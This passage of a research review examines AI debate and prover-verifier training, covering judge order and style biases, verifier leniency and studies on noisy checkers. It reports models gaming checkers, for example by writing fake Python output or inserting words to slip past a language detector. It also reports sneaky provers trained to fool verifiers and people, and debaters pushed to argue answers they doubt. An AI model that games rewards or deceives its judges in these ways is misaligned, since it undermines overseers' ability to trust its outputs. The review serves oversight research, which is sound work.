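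Equally strong debaters can still face another problem, the obfuscated argument, which is a false argument that one debater can produce efficiently but the other cannot efficiently refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents rules designed to prevent it. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob can then either pick one sub-claim to debate further or show that the claim is too sensitive to errors in a few of them, in which case Alice loses.

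Suppose Alice and Bob both accept that a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice lists two thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so at least a sixth of the papers are on her list wrongly. A random paper from the list then has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of being a wrong entry, and Bob would find one about 96% of the time with eleven independent draws. If Alice instead lists 50 out of 99 papers, a single wrong entry could overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules don't allow her to rely on such an argument.

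Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy for the arguments as well as the answers, and on every individual question. The earlier prover–estimator debate protocol has a weaker guarantee. Bob can beat each of Alice's dishonest strategies, but his winning strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways. Trained debaters would be honest "on all but a small fraction of questions", and the patchy judge shows why it matters which questions are the exceptions. Li and colleagues also consider dominant strategies much easier to train towards. Their proof still assumes that the judge rules correctly on the sub-claim where the debate ends, so the guarantee would fail if the pull on that sub-claim were strong enough.

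### What the debaters know

A debater who isn't sure of the truth can be honest only in the sense of being sincere, which means arguing for its best guess. If that guess is right with probability g, and the truth's margin is the same whichever answer is true, sincerity is worth (2g − 1)(2p − 1) more than arguing for the opposite answer. Ignorance, like random flips, therefore weakens the incentive without reversing it. With g = 0.75 and p = 0.8, sincerity is worth 0.3, compared with 0.6 when the debater knows the truth. But sincere debaters are then wrong a quarter of the time, and if they share a mistake, the judge will never hear the objection to it. Carro and colleagues cite a finding from Elasky's team that debate helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge does.

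Debaters' uncertainty does more damage when the judge leans towards one of the answers. With the earlier truth signal of 0.8 and pull of 0.6, a debater who knows the truth does best to tell it, because the truth wins 55% of the time even when the pull opposes it. Suppose instead that both debaters think answer A has a 60% chance of being true, and the judge's pull favours B. If A is true, it beats B 55% of the time. If B is true, the pull adds to the truth signal and A wins only 20% of the time. Overall, A beats B in 41% of debates, so both debaters do better to answer B, which they think is probably false. Answering A becomes the better choice only if they are at least 86% sure of it. A pull too weak to make well-informed debaters lie can therefore lead uncertain ones to give an answer they doubt, especially if they know the judge's opinions better than they know the subject.

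### When the margin is thin

In theory, honesty is just as dominant when the truth wins with probability p = 0.51 as when p = 0.8. But a debater is trained only on wins and losses, and it needs more of them the closer p is to 0.5. Distinguishing p from an even chance by two standard errors takes about 4 ÷ (2p − 1)² debates in which the answers differ, or about 11 debates for p = 0.8, 400 for p = 0.55 and 10,000 for p = 0.51.

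*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar dependence for a single model that learns from a checker's noisy rewards. Let J be the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share x of wrong answers then changes at the rate

dx/dt = −η · (J/σ) · x²(1 − x)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the rewards. Wrong answers die out only if J is positive, the same condition as for random checker errors in the Egashira study. J also multiplies the speed. A debate judge accepts the true answer with probability p and the false one with probability 1 − p, so the corresponding J is 2p − 1. The equation has no opponent in it, but by this measure a model that starts with half its answers wrong would learn thirty times more slowly at p = 0.51 than at p = 0.8.

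Learning also slows as x approaches zero, and something similar happens in debate when debaters rarely lie. Suppose each debater lies independently in 1% of debates. Their answers then differ in only about 2% of debates, and the other verdicts give no information about whether truth beats falsehood. At p = 0.51, getting the 10,000 informative debates would take about 500,000 debates in total.

The value of p can also change during training, because it depends on how well the honest side can expose a lie. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents can sometimes prevent this. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions worked without one.

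## What changes when there is one prover or the roles are unequal?

In the debates of the last section, both debaters could choose either answer, and a coin could decide who spoke first. A prover–verifier game lacks this symmetry. The verifier accepts or rejects a single solution, so there is no opposing speech to swap it with. A judge's preference for long or confident text favours one side in a debate, but in a prover–verifier game it makes the verifier more lenient towards any solution written that way. Whether this rewards mistakes depends on how often the verifier accepts right and wrong solutions.

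### Acceptance rates

Let A be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct solution, and W the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. Suppose the prover earns 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it doesn't, and that the chance of acceptance depends only on whether the solution is correct. Correct solutions then earn A on average and incorrect ones earn W, so the prover earns more by being correct whenever A is greater than W. The gap A − W is J from *Rate or Fate?* and corresponds to the truth's margin in a debate.

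Uniform leniency or harshness doesn't change this incentive. A lenient verifier that accepts correct solutions at a rate of 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.7 has a gap of 0.2, and so does a harsh one with rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The lenient verifier would be a poor filter because it accepts most wrong solutions, but the prover still gains 0.2 by being correct.

Leniency from a solution's style is easier to model as a shift in the verifier's log-odds. An equal shift for correct and incorrect solutions never reverses the gap in probability between them, but it can make that gap very small. In the table below, the verifier starts with log-odds of +0.5 for correct solutions and −0.5 for incorrect ones.

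| Leniency added (log-odds) | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Gap | Groups with eight identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 0.24 | 1% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 0.11 | 33% |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 0.02 | 85% |

The last column matters because developers commonly train on such verdicts with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, a model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the verifier accepts or rejects all of them, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the reward. The figures in the column are for groups of eight, assuming each solution has an even chance of being correct.

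Identical verdicts are common in practice. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small Qwen model write eight solutions to each of 24,998 mathematics problems. For about 65% of the problems, all eight solutions received the same verdict. The figure would have been about 9% if every solution had the same independent chance of passing. Much of the difference may be because some problems are easy for the model and others are hard.

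The verifier's errors were also correlated within groups, with a coefficient of 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight verdicts with that correlation carry only as much information as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Averaging over a group therefore removes less error than it would if verdicts were flipped independently at random, as the theory assumes. One cause of the correlation could be that solutions to the same problem tend to share a form, such as a fraction or a square root, that the verifier misreads each time.

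### Two kinds of random error

*Rate or Fate?* also tested the gap condition by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at fixed rates. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, it solved 20.8% with a perfect checker and 18.6% with a gap of 0.7. With a gap of zero it barely improved, to 13.4%, and with a gap of −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

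Checkers with equal gaps produced different training results. One had a gap of 0.3 because it accepted 30% of correct programs and no incorrect ones, and the model trained with it reached 16.0%. Another had the same gap because it accepted every correct program and 70% of incorrect ones, and the model trained with it reached 14.6%.

The learning equation of the last section can explain this difference, because it divides J by the spread of the rewards, σ. If 87% of solutions are wrong, σ is about 0.19 for the first checker and 0.44 for the second, so learning is more than twice as fast with the first. Once nearly all solutions are right, learning is faster with the second. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered its average score from 48.4 to 47.8, and accepting 10% of incorrect ones lowered it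 to 46.8.

### The most acceptable wrong answer

The gap condition assumes that all wrong solutions are equally likely to be accepted, but a prover can choose which kind to write. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. At first, a tenth of the wrong solutions are of one kind that passes 95% of the time, while the rest pass 23% of the time. Although the average gap is 0.6, a prover rewarded for acceptance gets an average reward of 0.95 by always writing that kind, compared with 0.90 by always being correct.

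As training makes this kind more common, W rises from 30% towards 95%, although the verifier has not changed. A gap measured before training can therefore be misleading. Being correct is the prover's best strategy only if some correct solution it can write is more likely to pass than any wrong one it can write.

The same comparison shows why wrongful rejections often do less damage. If the verifier rejects one form of correct answer, the prover can switch to another. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. The Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated words that got its answers past the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than with an accurate checker.

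Wrongful acceptances were harder to recover from. Another of the team's checkers accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but their accuracy stopped rising early. When the word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

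With either word, right and wrong answers that contained it earned the same reward. The outcome depended on what else tended to appear in answers with that word. Egashira's team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and checked whether outputs containing each phrase were usually better or worse than average. Rewarding common phrases tended to cause a collapse if they accompanied worse answers and a plateau if they accompanied better ones. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly repaired a plateau, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.

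Egashira's team planted these errors, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The original tests, about three per exercise, accept some wrong programs every time. Zhang trained one set of models on these tests and another on about a hundred extra tests per exercise. After 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 percentage points worse on new problems, even though nearly half of the falsely rewarded programs contained real bugs. A gap above 0.75 points was unlikely.

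The share of falsely rewarded programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. One likely reason is that correct programs normally pass the original tests too, so a wrong program can earn the same reward as a correct one but not a higher one. The gaps in the tests also differ between exercises, so no single trick works on all of them as "python" did. These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model trained for longer might find more to exploit.

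Zhang could also predict which exercises would produce the most false rewards. Before training, a model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Training later tended to reward more wrong programs on the exercises with higher counts, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### When correct answers are hard to find

A prover can do better by submitting a wrong answer even if the judge accepts correct answers more often, because a wrong answer may be easier to produce. Suppose correct solutions pass 90% of the time, but the prover finds one in only half of its honest attempts, and its failed attempts pass 23% of the time. An honest attempt then passes with probability 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.565, so the prover does better with a polished fake that passes 60% of the time. On an easier problem, where 90% of honest attempts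 find a correct solution, an honest attempt passes with probability 0.83 and is the better choice.

Correct solutions can also incur a larger penalty than wrong ones, for instance if they are longer and training penalises length. The gap then has to exceed the extra penalty for the prover to benefit from being correct. With a gap of 0.20 and an extra penalty of 0.15, the prover still gains 0.05 by being correct. If 20% of verdicts then flip at random, the gap shrinks to 0.12 and the wrong solution earns more reward. Random flips can therefore reverse the incentive here, which they could not do in the earlier payoff table.

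In the extreme case, the prover never finds a correct solution. *Rate or Fate?* points out that this kind of training then can't make progress on the problem, however good the verifier is, because it can only make the model do more often what it already does occasionally.

### Training the verifier as well

The verifiers above stay fixed while the prover learns. In the original prover–verifier games, both learn, so the verifier can learn to reject wrong answers it used to accept. Anil and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on which one commits to a strategy first.

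Their simplest example has a prover who sees a bit, 0 or 1, and always wants the verifier to answer 1. The prover can report the bit truthfully or send a blank, but it can't send a 1 when the bit is 0. If the verifier commits first to answering 1 only when it receives a 1, the prover's best response is to send a 1 whenever it can, and the verifier is always right. If the prover commits first, it does best to send only blanks and leave the verifier to guess, because any informative message would also help the verifier recognise the zeros.

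High accuracy during training doesn't prove that a verifier is checking anything, since it may have learned to recognise some habit of its prover. To test for this, Anil's team froze the verifier, kept optimising the prover against it, and then optimised the messages directly. The verifier still rejected all or nearly all false claims in both the bit example and the search for a coloured plus sign, whereas a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. This attack looks for the wrong answer the verifier is most likely to accept, rather than an average one, although it could miss some that are hard to find.

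Kirchner and colleagues built this search into training with their sneaky prover. They used models from the GPT-4 family, added about 100,000 synthetic problems to the real ones, and trained the prover and verifier on separate halves. Each round began by training a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds. If a solution scored above average, the prover's reward was that score when the solution suited its role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and the negative of that score when it didn't. All other solutions received a reward of −1.

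The team also tried rewarding the prover only for being convincing, with no role or answer key in its reward. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%, so the most convincing solutions it found were mostly wrong. Adding these solutions to the next verifier's training data generally made the following attack take longer.

The verifier's size also mattered. In the main version of the game, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack for 8,000 steps after the initial round. Those with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fourth round after the initial one, and with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover also did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier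 Games* reports that solutions became only slightly easier to follow in a preliminary trial with a verifier of just half a billion parameters.

Kirchner's team then gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The sneaky result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests that hurried people also miss the mistakes that survive training against a small model.

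### A critic who always argues for rejection

When there is no answer key for training a verifier, giving the prover an opponent may help instead. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained some models to win debates about long texts and others to persuade a judge with no opponent. Model judges answered more accurately after the debaters were trained, but the researchers found no such improvement from training the lone persuaders.

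Proposer–critic debate also provides an opponent, but the roles are fixed, so the proposer always argues that the solution is correct and the critic always argues that it is incorrect. If the judge favours the critic's place in the transcript or a fault-finding style, that preference biases the judge against correct solutions.

Suppose a judge's log-odds of accepting a solution are +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is incorrect, before a bias towards the critic subtracts 1.5 from both. The bias lowers the acceptance rate from 73% to 38% for correct solutions and from 27% to 8% for incorrect ones. The judge's verdicts are then poor labels, because it rejects most correct solutions. But the proposer still gets a much higher expected reward for correct solutions, as it would with a harsh verifier.

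This protection disappears if the critic is more persuasive against correct solutions than against incorrect ones. This can happen when a correct proof is long and awkward, which gives the critic many steps to attack, and an incorrect one is short and smooth. If the critic lowers the correct proof's score by 2.5 and the incorrect proof's by 0.4, the judge accepts the correct proof 18% of the time and the incorrect one 20% of the time. Training encourages such attacks because the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution. If the critic could persuade the judge to reject almost every solution, the proposer would have almost no reward to learn from.

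The bias can also favour the proposer. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, Alice offers a solution, Bob criticises it and Alice replies, so a judge who favours the last speaker would accept too many solutions. Swapping the two models' roles would give each model the advantage equally often, but the last speaker would still always be defending the solution.

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, which loosens the link between role and verdict. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. When a judge heard only the proposer's defence, it became more willing to accept solutions, right or wrong. In three of the pairs, replacing the defence with a debate lowered the acceptance of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the rejection of correct ones about the same, which widened the gap between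 how often judges accepted correct and wrong solutions.

In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. The critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions, and the judges checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Judges who rely on a critic in this way are especially vulnerable to critics who always argue for rejection.

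### A trained prover–estimator debate

In prover–estimator debate, the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the second player, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks the claim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough to check. In theory, this stops a dishonest prover from hiding a flaw among many claims, if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and the prover's breakdown does not depend on tiny changes in them.

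In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game. The prover and estimator started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and debated answers to questions about long passages. Larger commercial models checked the final claims by majority vote over several checks. After each round of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probability and the checkers' verdict. Every fifth round, they trained the prover to expose the estimator's errors and reach correct answers.

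Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 0.5. Such an estimate is about equally far off whether a claim is true or false, so the prover has no particular error to exploit.

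Guan and Hou conclude that models can fail to learn a game even when it has the right incentives. They attribute this to the structure of the game and not just to the size of the models. But the 1-billion-parameter prover trained at most 20 times in 100 rounds, and by their own measurements its behaviour hardly changed. The experiment therefore can't show which strategy the rewards would have favoured if the prover had learned. Guan and Hou also say that the checkers' verdicts were noisy and that the experiment did not include deliberately hidden flaws. They suggest starting with claims that a program can check and training the estimator on those before it faces a prover that is also learning.

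## How strongly do speaking order and presentation sway judges of AI debates?

Most of the earlier examples used invented values for a judge's order bias b and for the weight λ it gives to length. The effect of these preferences depends on their size relative to the truth signal, and several groups have now measured them in people and in language models. The results range from no detectable effect to a very strong order bias. One model was right in five out of six debates when the true side came first, but wrong in most of the same debates when the true side came second.

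### Style in the detective debates

Liu and colleagues built their debates from four short mysteries with known solutions, such as the disappearance of a diamond necklace at a party. They chose as the innocent suspect the person whom readers of a mystery website most often wrongly suspected. Two language models, each accusing a different suspect, took turns describing the scene, arguing their case and rebutting the other side. The 369 participants had not read the mysteries and relied entirely on these six speeches. Each participant judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the real culprit.

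Each mystery had one plain debate and 16 versions in which Liu's team rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal, for a total of 68 debates. The team used four styles, each applied to the true side as often as to the false side.

| Style | What the rewriting did | Shift towards the rewritten side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anchoring** | Kept returning to the facts in the side's own opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
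| **Fallacies** | Used a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| **Jargon** | Put ordinary facts into legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| **Length** | Added a second supporting reason and more detail | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Taken together, the four styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Participants chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when that speaker had the rewritten speeches, and 50% of the time when the second speaker had them. The 8.6 points are half of this gap, so a debater does about 17 points better using one of these styles against a plain opponent than speaking plainly against an opponent who uses one.

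No style had a statistically significant effect by itself, because only 72 to 76 people judged each one. All four estimated effects were in the same direction, and chance could easily explain the differences between them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this kind of rewriting sways people, but not that length sways them more than jargon does.

Of the 72 people who read a plain debate, 71% chose the first speaker's suspect, slightly more than when the first speaker's speeches had been rewritten. If that figure is accurate, the styles helped only the second speaker, by 21 points. But with so few readers, it could easily be ten points too high, in which case the styles helped both speakers.

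Before recruiting human judges, Liu's team tested the rewritten debates on six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed away from it, and otherwise generated the debate again. The 8.6 points therefore apply to speeches selected for swaying a judge, not to wordy or jargon-filled speeches in general. This selection is fairly similar to training, which also reinforces whatever works on the judge. Because the team selected debates using models but measured the effect on people, the human result is not just an artefact of picking lucky cases. It suggests that a debater trained against a model judge could learn habits that also work on people.

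The rewriting adds about 0.37 to a side's score on the log-odds scale. In the summer debate, where the truth signal was 0.8, the honest side's chance of winning would fall from 69% to 61% if only the liar used such a style, so lying would still be the worse choice. In the detective debates, the truth signal minus any pull was only about 0.08, so the same style would give the liar the better chance. If both debaters use the style, the effects roughly cancel.

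Most participants could not tell when they were reading a rewritten debate. Afterwards, 55% of those who had read one reported biased behaviour by a debater, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the rewritten side. They chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%) but were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). This is expected because the style appears equally often on both sides, so a judge who discounts it penalises the honest debater as often as the liar.

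Experience and confidence did not protect participants from error either. Participants who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Those who were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity, though this difference was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. Familiarity with the particular bias did not affect how often participants followed it.

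Attention to the evidence helped people find the culprit in at least one mystery, about a missing necklace. The decisive clue was high-heel marks in a carpet. Among people who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 85% named the culprit, compared with 25% of the rest, many of whom chose a colonel with large pockets. Across all four mysteries, however, people who relied on physical evidence chose the rewritten side 69% of the time, no less often than others did.

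### Order and difficulty in the same four mysteries

Speaking order seems to have mattered more than style. Across all 369 participants, as noted earlier, accuracy was 63% when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates alone, it was 75% (32 people) and 32% (40 people). These figures would correspond to an order bias of about 0.9, more than twice the effect of the rewriting.

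But the order never changed within a mystery. The debater accusing the real culprit spoke first in every debate about the missing quarterback and the necklace, and the debater accusing the innocent suspect spoke first in every debate about the briefcase and the leprechaun's trophy. Liu and colleagues argue that this design avoids confounding because the true side speaks first in half of the mysteries. That keeps order from correlating with truth, but order can still correlate with difficulty. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two mysteries where the true side spoke first, and 29% and 51% in the other two.

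The reported p-value for the order effect is below 0.001, but it was calculated as if each participant were a separate test of speaking order. Adding participants gives a better estimate of how hard each mystery is, but there are still only four mysteries. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that the true side opened in the two easiest mysteries. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that people favour the first speaker, however large the gap. The style result does not have this weakness, because every style appeared on both sides of every mystery.

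The six screening models read the same four plain debates and chose the second speaker's suspect in 15 of 24 verdicts, whereas 71% of the human readers chose the first speaker's. If the first speakers had simply had the better case, the models would probably have favored them too. This difference makes a real order effect in people somewhat more likely, but people and models may also find different arguments convincing, and four debates are too few to tell which explanation is right.

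### The same arguments in both orders

Showing a judge the same arguments in both orders helps separate the effect of order from that of content. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had debaters who had read a science-fiction story argue over a question about it before a judge who had not read it. They found that model judges had strong biases related to position and length. To counter these biases, they had the models judge every debate twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time, and limited each argument to 150 words. The model judges then answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with 48% without any debate. The result shows that debate can help biased judges when experimenters limit the effects of the biases, but it doesn't show how much the biases reduce accuracy without those controls.

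The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues fill this gap. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements, with three rounds per debate. They wrote simultaneously and used at most 100 words per speech. Model judges read each debate with the true side first in every round, and again with the true side second. In some runs, the prompt also gave the judge a true general belief about the topic. The last two columns of the table show the accuracies converted to log-odds, as for the detective debates earlier.

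| Judge | Belief in the prompt | Accuracy, true side first | Accuracy, true side second | Order bias (b) | Truth signal minus pull (d − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | none | 83% | 42% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | none | 68% | 27% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | true | 90% | 59% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | true | 87% | 54% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | true | 95% | 29% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
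| **Claude Sonnet 4** | true | 91% | 96% | −0.4 | 2.7 |

The three small models show an order bias about as large as the plain detective debates suggest for people, but here differences between stories can't explain it. Even with a true belief in the prompt, Gemma was wrong in most debates when the true side came second. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better when the true side came second, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.25). With a false belief in the prompt instead, Claude was right in 7% of debates in one order and 9% in the other.

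An experiment that uses only one order can reach the wrong conclusion about whether debate helps or harms a judge's accuracy. When its prompt included no belief, Llama chose the true statement 74% of the time before it read the debate. Reading the debate raised this to 83% in one order and lowered it to 42% in the other.

Gemma started at 72% and lost accuracy in both orders, though far more when the true side came second. Its stated confidence stayed above 93 out of 100 in every condition, so nobody could have used it to spot where accuracy collapsed. Gemma's d − c is also slightly negative, so order wasn't its only weakness.

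### Why the favoured position changes

The small models favoured the first speaker, but an earlier experiment by the same group found the opposite. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In one part of the experiment, the debaters spoke in turn. Each of the six pairs of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for a total of 290 debates per pair. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about half of a pair's debates, but in five of the six pairs it won significantly more.

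The exception was the pairing of OpenAI's o3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most and least persuasive of the four. This is probably because o3 was so much more persuasive that it usually won regardless of speaking order. The questions had no true answers, so the experiment shows an advantage for the second speaker but not how much that advantage would reduce judges' accuracy.

Carro's team suggest two reasons for the second speaker's advantage. It can respond to the first speaker's latest point in the same round, and nobody can answer its final speech. Being able to respond would help even with a perfectly fair judge, as moving last did in the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues. Having the final speech may help because the judge gives unanswered points more weight than they deserve.

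In simultaneous debates, any effect of order comes mainly from how the judge reacts to it, and for Haiku this effect seems to have been modest. In these debates, Carro and colleagues swapped both the debaters' sides and the order of their arguments, and collected 24 verdicts per question. On average, Haiku favoured the same answer in 85% of them. If order alone had decided the verdicts, each answer would have won half the time.

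In the detective debates, people tended to choose the first speaker even though the debaters took turns. This is compatible with the account above because the second speaker had little extra information to use. Liu's team told each model to ignore its opponent in the main argument. For the rebuttal, they gave it the planned content of the opposing case rather than the opponent's actual words, and did not allow new evidence. The second speaker still had the last word, but the format otherwise resembled a simultaneous debate. The first speaker also introduced the case to people who knew nothing about it, which may have affected how they read everything that followed.

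The format alone cannot explain the direction of the bias, because the screening models leaned towards the second speaker in the same debates. One of them, GPT-4.1 Mini, chose the second speaker in all four plain debates. Carro and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their two experiments, which differed in both judge and format. Anyone using a new judge or a new format therefore has to measure the direction of the bias rather than rely on earlier work.

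Speaking order can also affect the debaters rather than the judge. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. Without a judge, the three models discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds and chose an answer by majority vote. When the two sides would have answered differently alone and the group chose one of those two answers, it chose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

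The first speaker's advantage probably arises because early answers shape later ones, and only the first speaker answers without having read anyone else's view. A simple preference for one place in the transcript is unlikely to be the main cause, because every model had read several messages from the others by the final vote. When Xu and colleagues prompted the stronger model to be less agreeable, it gave way less, and its answer prevailed about 10 points more often when it spoke last. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which models read viewpoints written independently of one another and were influenced more by the later ones. This fits the idea that the first speaker's advantage comes from models responding to one another.

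These models were cooperating, but a debater rewarded for winning has no reason to adopt its opponent's answer. The finding is therefore more relevant to panels of judges who confer than to the two debaters they judge.

Such influence may also wear off. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had models play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and tested all six speaking orders. Order had a significant effect on the average attitude in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the early rounds, all three models expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican opened and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did, but by the closing remarks it mattered little who had opened. The debates ran for ten rounds, compared with four in the experiment by Xu's team, and the partisans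 were told to keep their political identities. Either difference could explain why the effect faded here but lasted in the Xu experiment.

### Are stronger judges less biased?

Position flips become rarer as judges become more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges was −0.96. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, had a 32% flip rate and chose the better response in only 46% of the 419 pairs.

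The MiniMax models flipped far less often, but M2.7, the newest of the four releases, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, the highest rate among them. A newer judge is therefore not always less biased. These judges compared pairs of short responses. The rates may differ in a debate, where each side attacks the other and the judge has much more text to read.

A lower flip rate also doesn't prove that the order bias is smaller. A verdict flips when the judge's preference for a position outweighs the difference it sees in content, and a better judge sees a larger difference. Suppose two judges have the same order bias of 0.9. The first has a truth signal of 0.7, so its accuracy is 83% when the true side speaks first and 45% when it speaks second. The second has a truth signal of 2.7, so its accuracy is 97% and 86%. The gap between the two orders is 38 points for the first judge and 11 for the second.

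Claude Sonnet 4 seems to differ from the small models in more than its truth signal. With an order bias of 0.9, it should have scored about 97% and 86%, but it scored 91% and 96%. However, it had already chosen the true statement in 91% of cases before reading the debates, partly because the prompt had given it a true belief. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how Claude would react to speaking order on a question it could not answer for itself, which is the situation debate is meant for.

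A small gap between the two orders can also grow again if training makes the false side's arguments nearly as convincing as the true side's. The truth signal then weakens, and an order bias that used to decide only a few debates decides many. Measuring the bias with weak or obvious liars may therefore understate its importance in training.

More able judges aren't always less susceptible to style, either. Of the six models that Liu's team used for screening, only GPT-5.4 chose the real culprit in all four plain debates. Yet it chose the innocent suspect in 23 of the 32 debates where the speeches accusing that suspect had been rewritten. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only two of the plain debates right, but in the 16 debates about those two mysteries where the false side's speeches had been rewritten, it switched to the innocent suspect only twice. The screening rule inflates such counts because it kept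 a rewritten debate only if at least one of the six models was swayed, so a model that switches verdicts easily causes more debates to be kept. The comparison also rests on four mysteries and a single verdict per model and debate. Even so, GPT-5.4's perfect score on the plain debates did not indicate how often a change of style would lead it to accuse the wrong person.

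## Do swapping and randomising cancel these biases?

Several procedures for controlling order bias are easy to confuse. In the summer debate, researchers could swap the labels on the two answers, print Bob's speeches above Alice's, let Bob speak first, have both write at the same time, or have Alice defend Bob's answer. Each changes something different, and none removes every bias in the log-odds sum.

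### What each device changes

| Device | What it cancels | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Swapping labels** | A preference for a name such as "A" or "Debater 1" | A second reading by the judge |
| **Showing both orders and averaging** | A preference for a place in the transcript | A second reading by the judge |
| **Keeping only verdicts that agree in both orders** | The same preference, among the verdicts that remain | A second reading, and many debates without a winner |
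| **Drawing one order at random** | The same preference, but only on average over many debates | Noisier rewards |
| **Writing simultaneously** | The advantage of having read the opponent's latest speech | No replies within a round |
| **Role swapping** | An advantage of one debater over the other | A second debate with new speeches |

A judge's preference for a label is hard to distinguish from a preference for a position because the argument that comes first is usually also labelled A. Khan and colleagues found that model judges chose A over B even after the arguments were swapped, which either preference could cause. Swapping the arguments while the labels stay in place reverses the effect of both preferences, so averaging the two results cancels both but doesn't show which one was present. Swapping only the labels doesn't cancel a position preference. Measuring the two preferences separately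 requires showing the judge all four combinations of argument order and label order.

Spreading the answers in a prompt's worked examples evenly over the option labels does not replace swapping. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this balancing may worsen position bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters.

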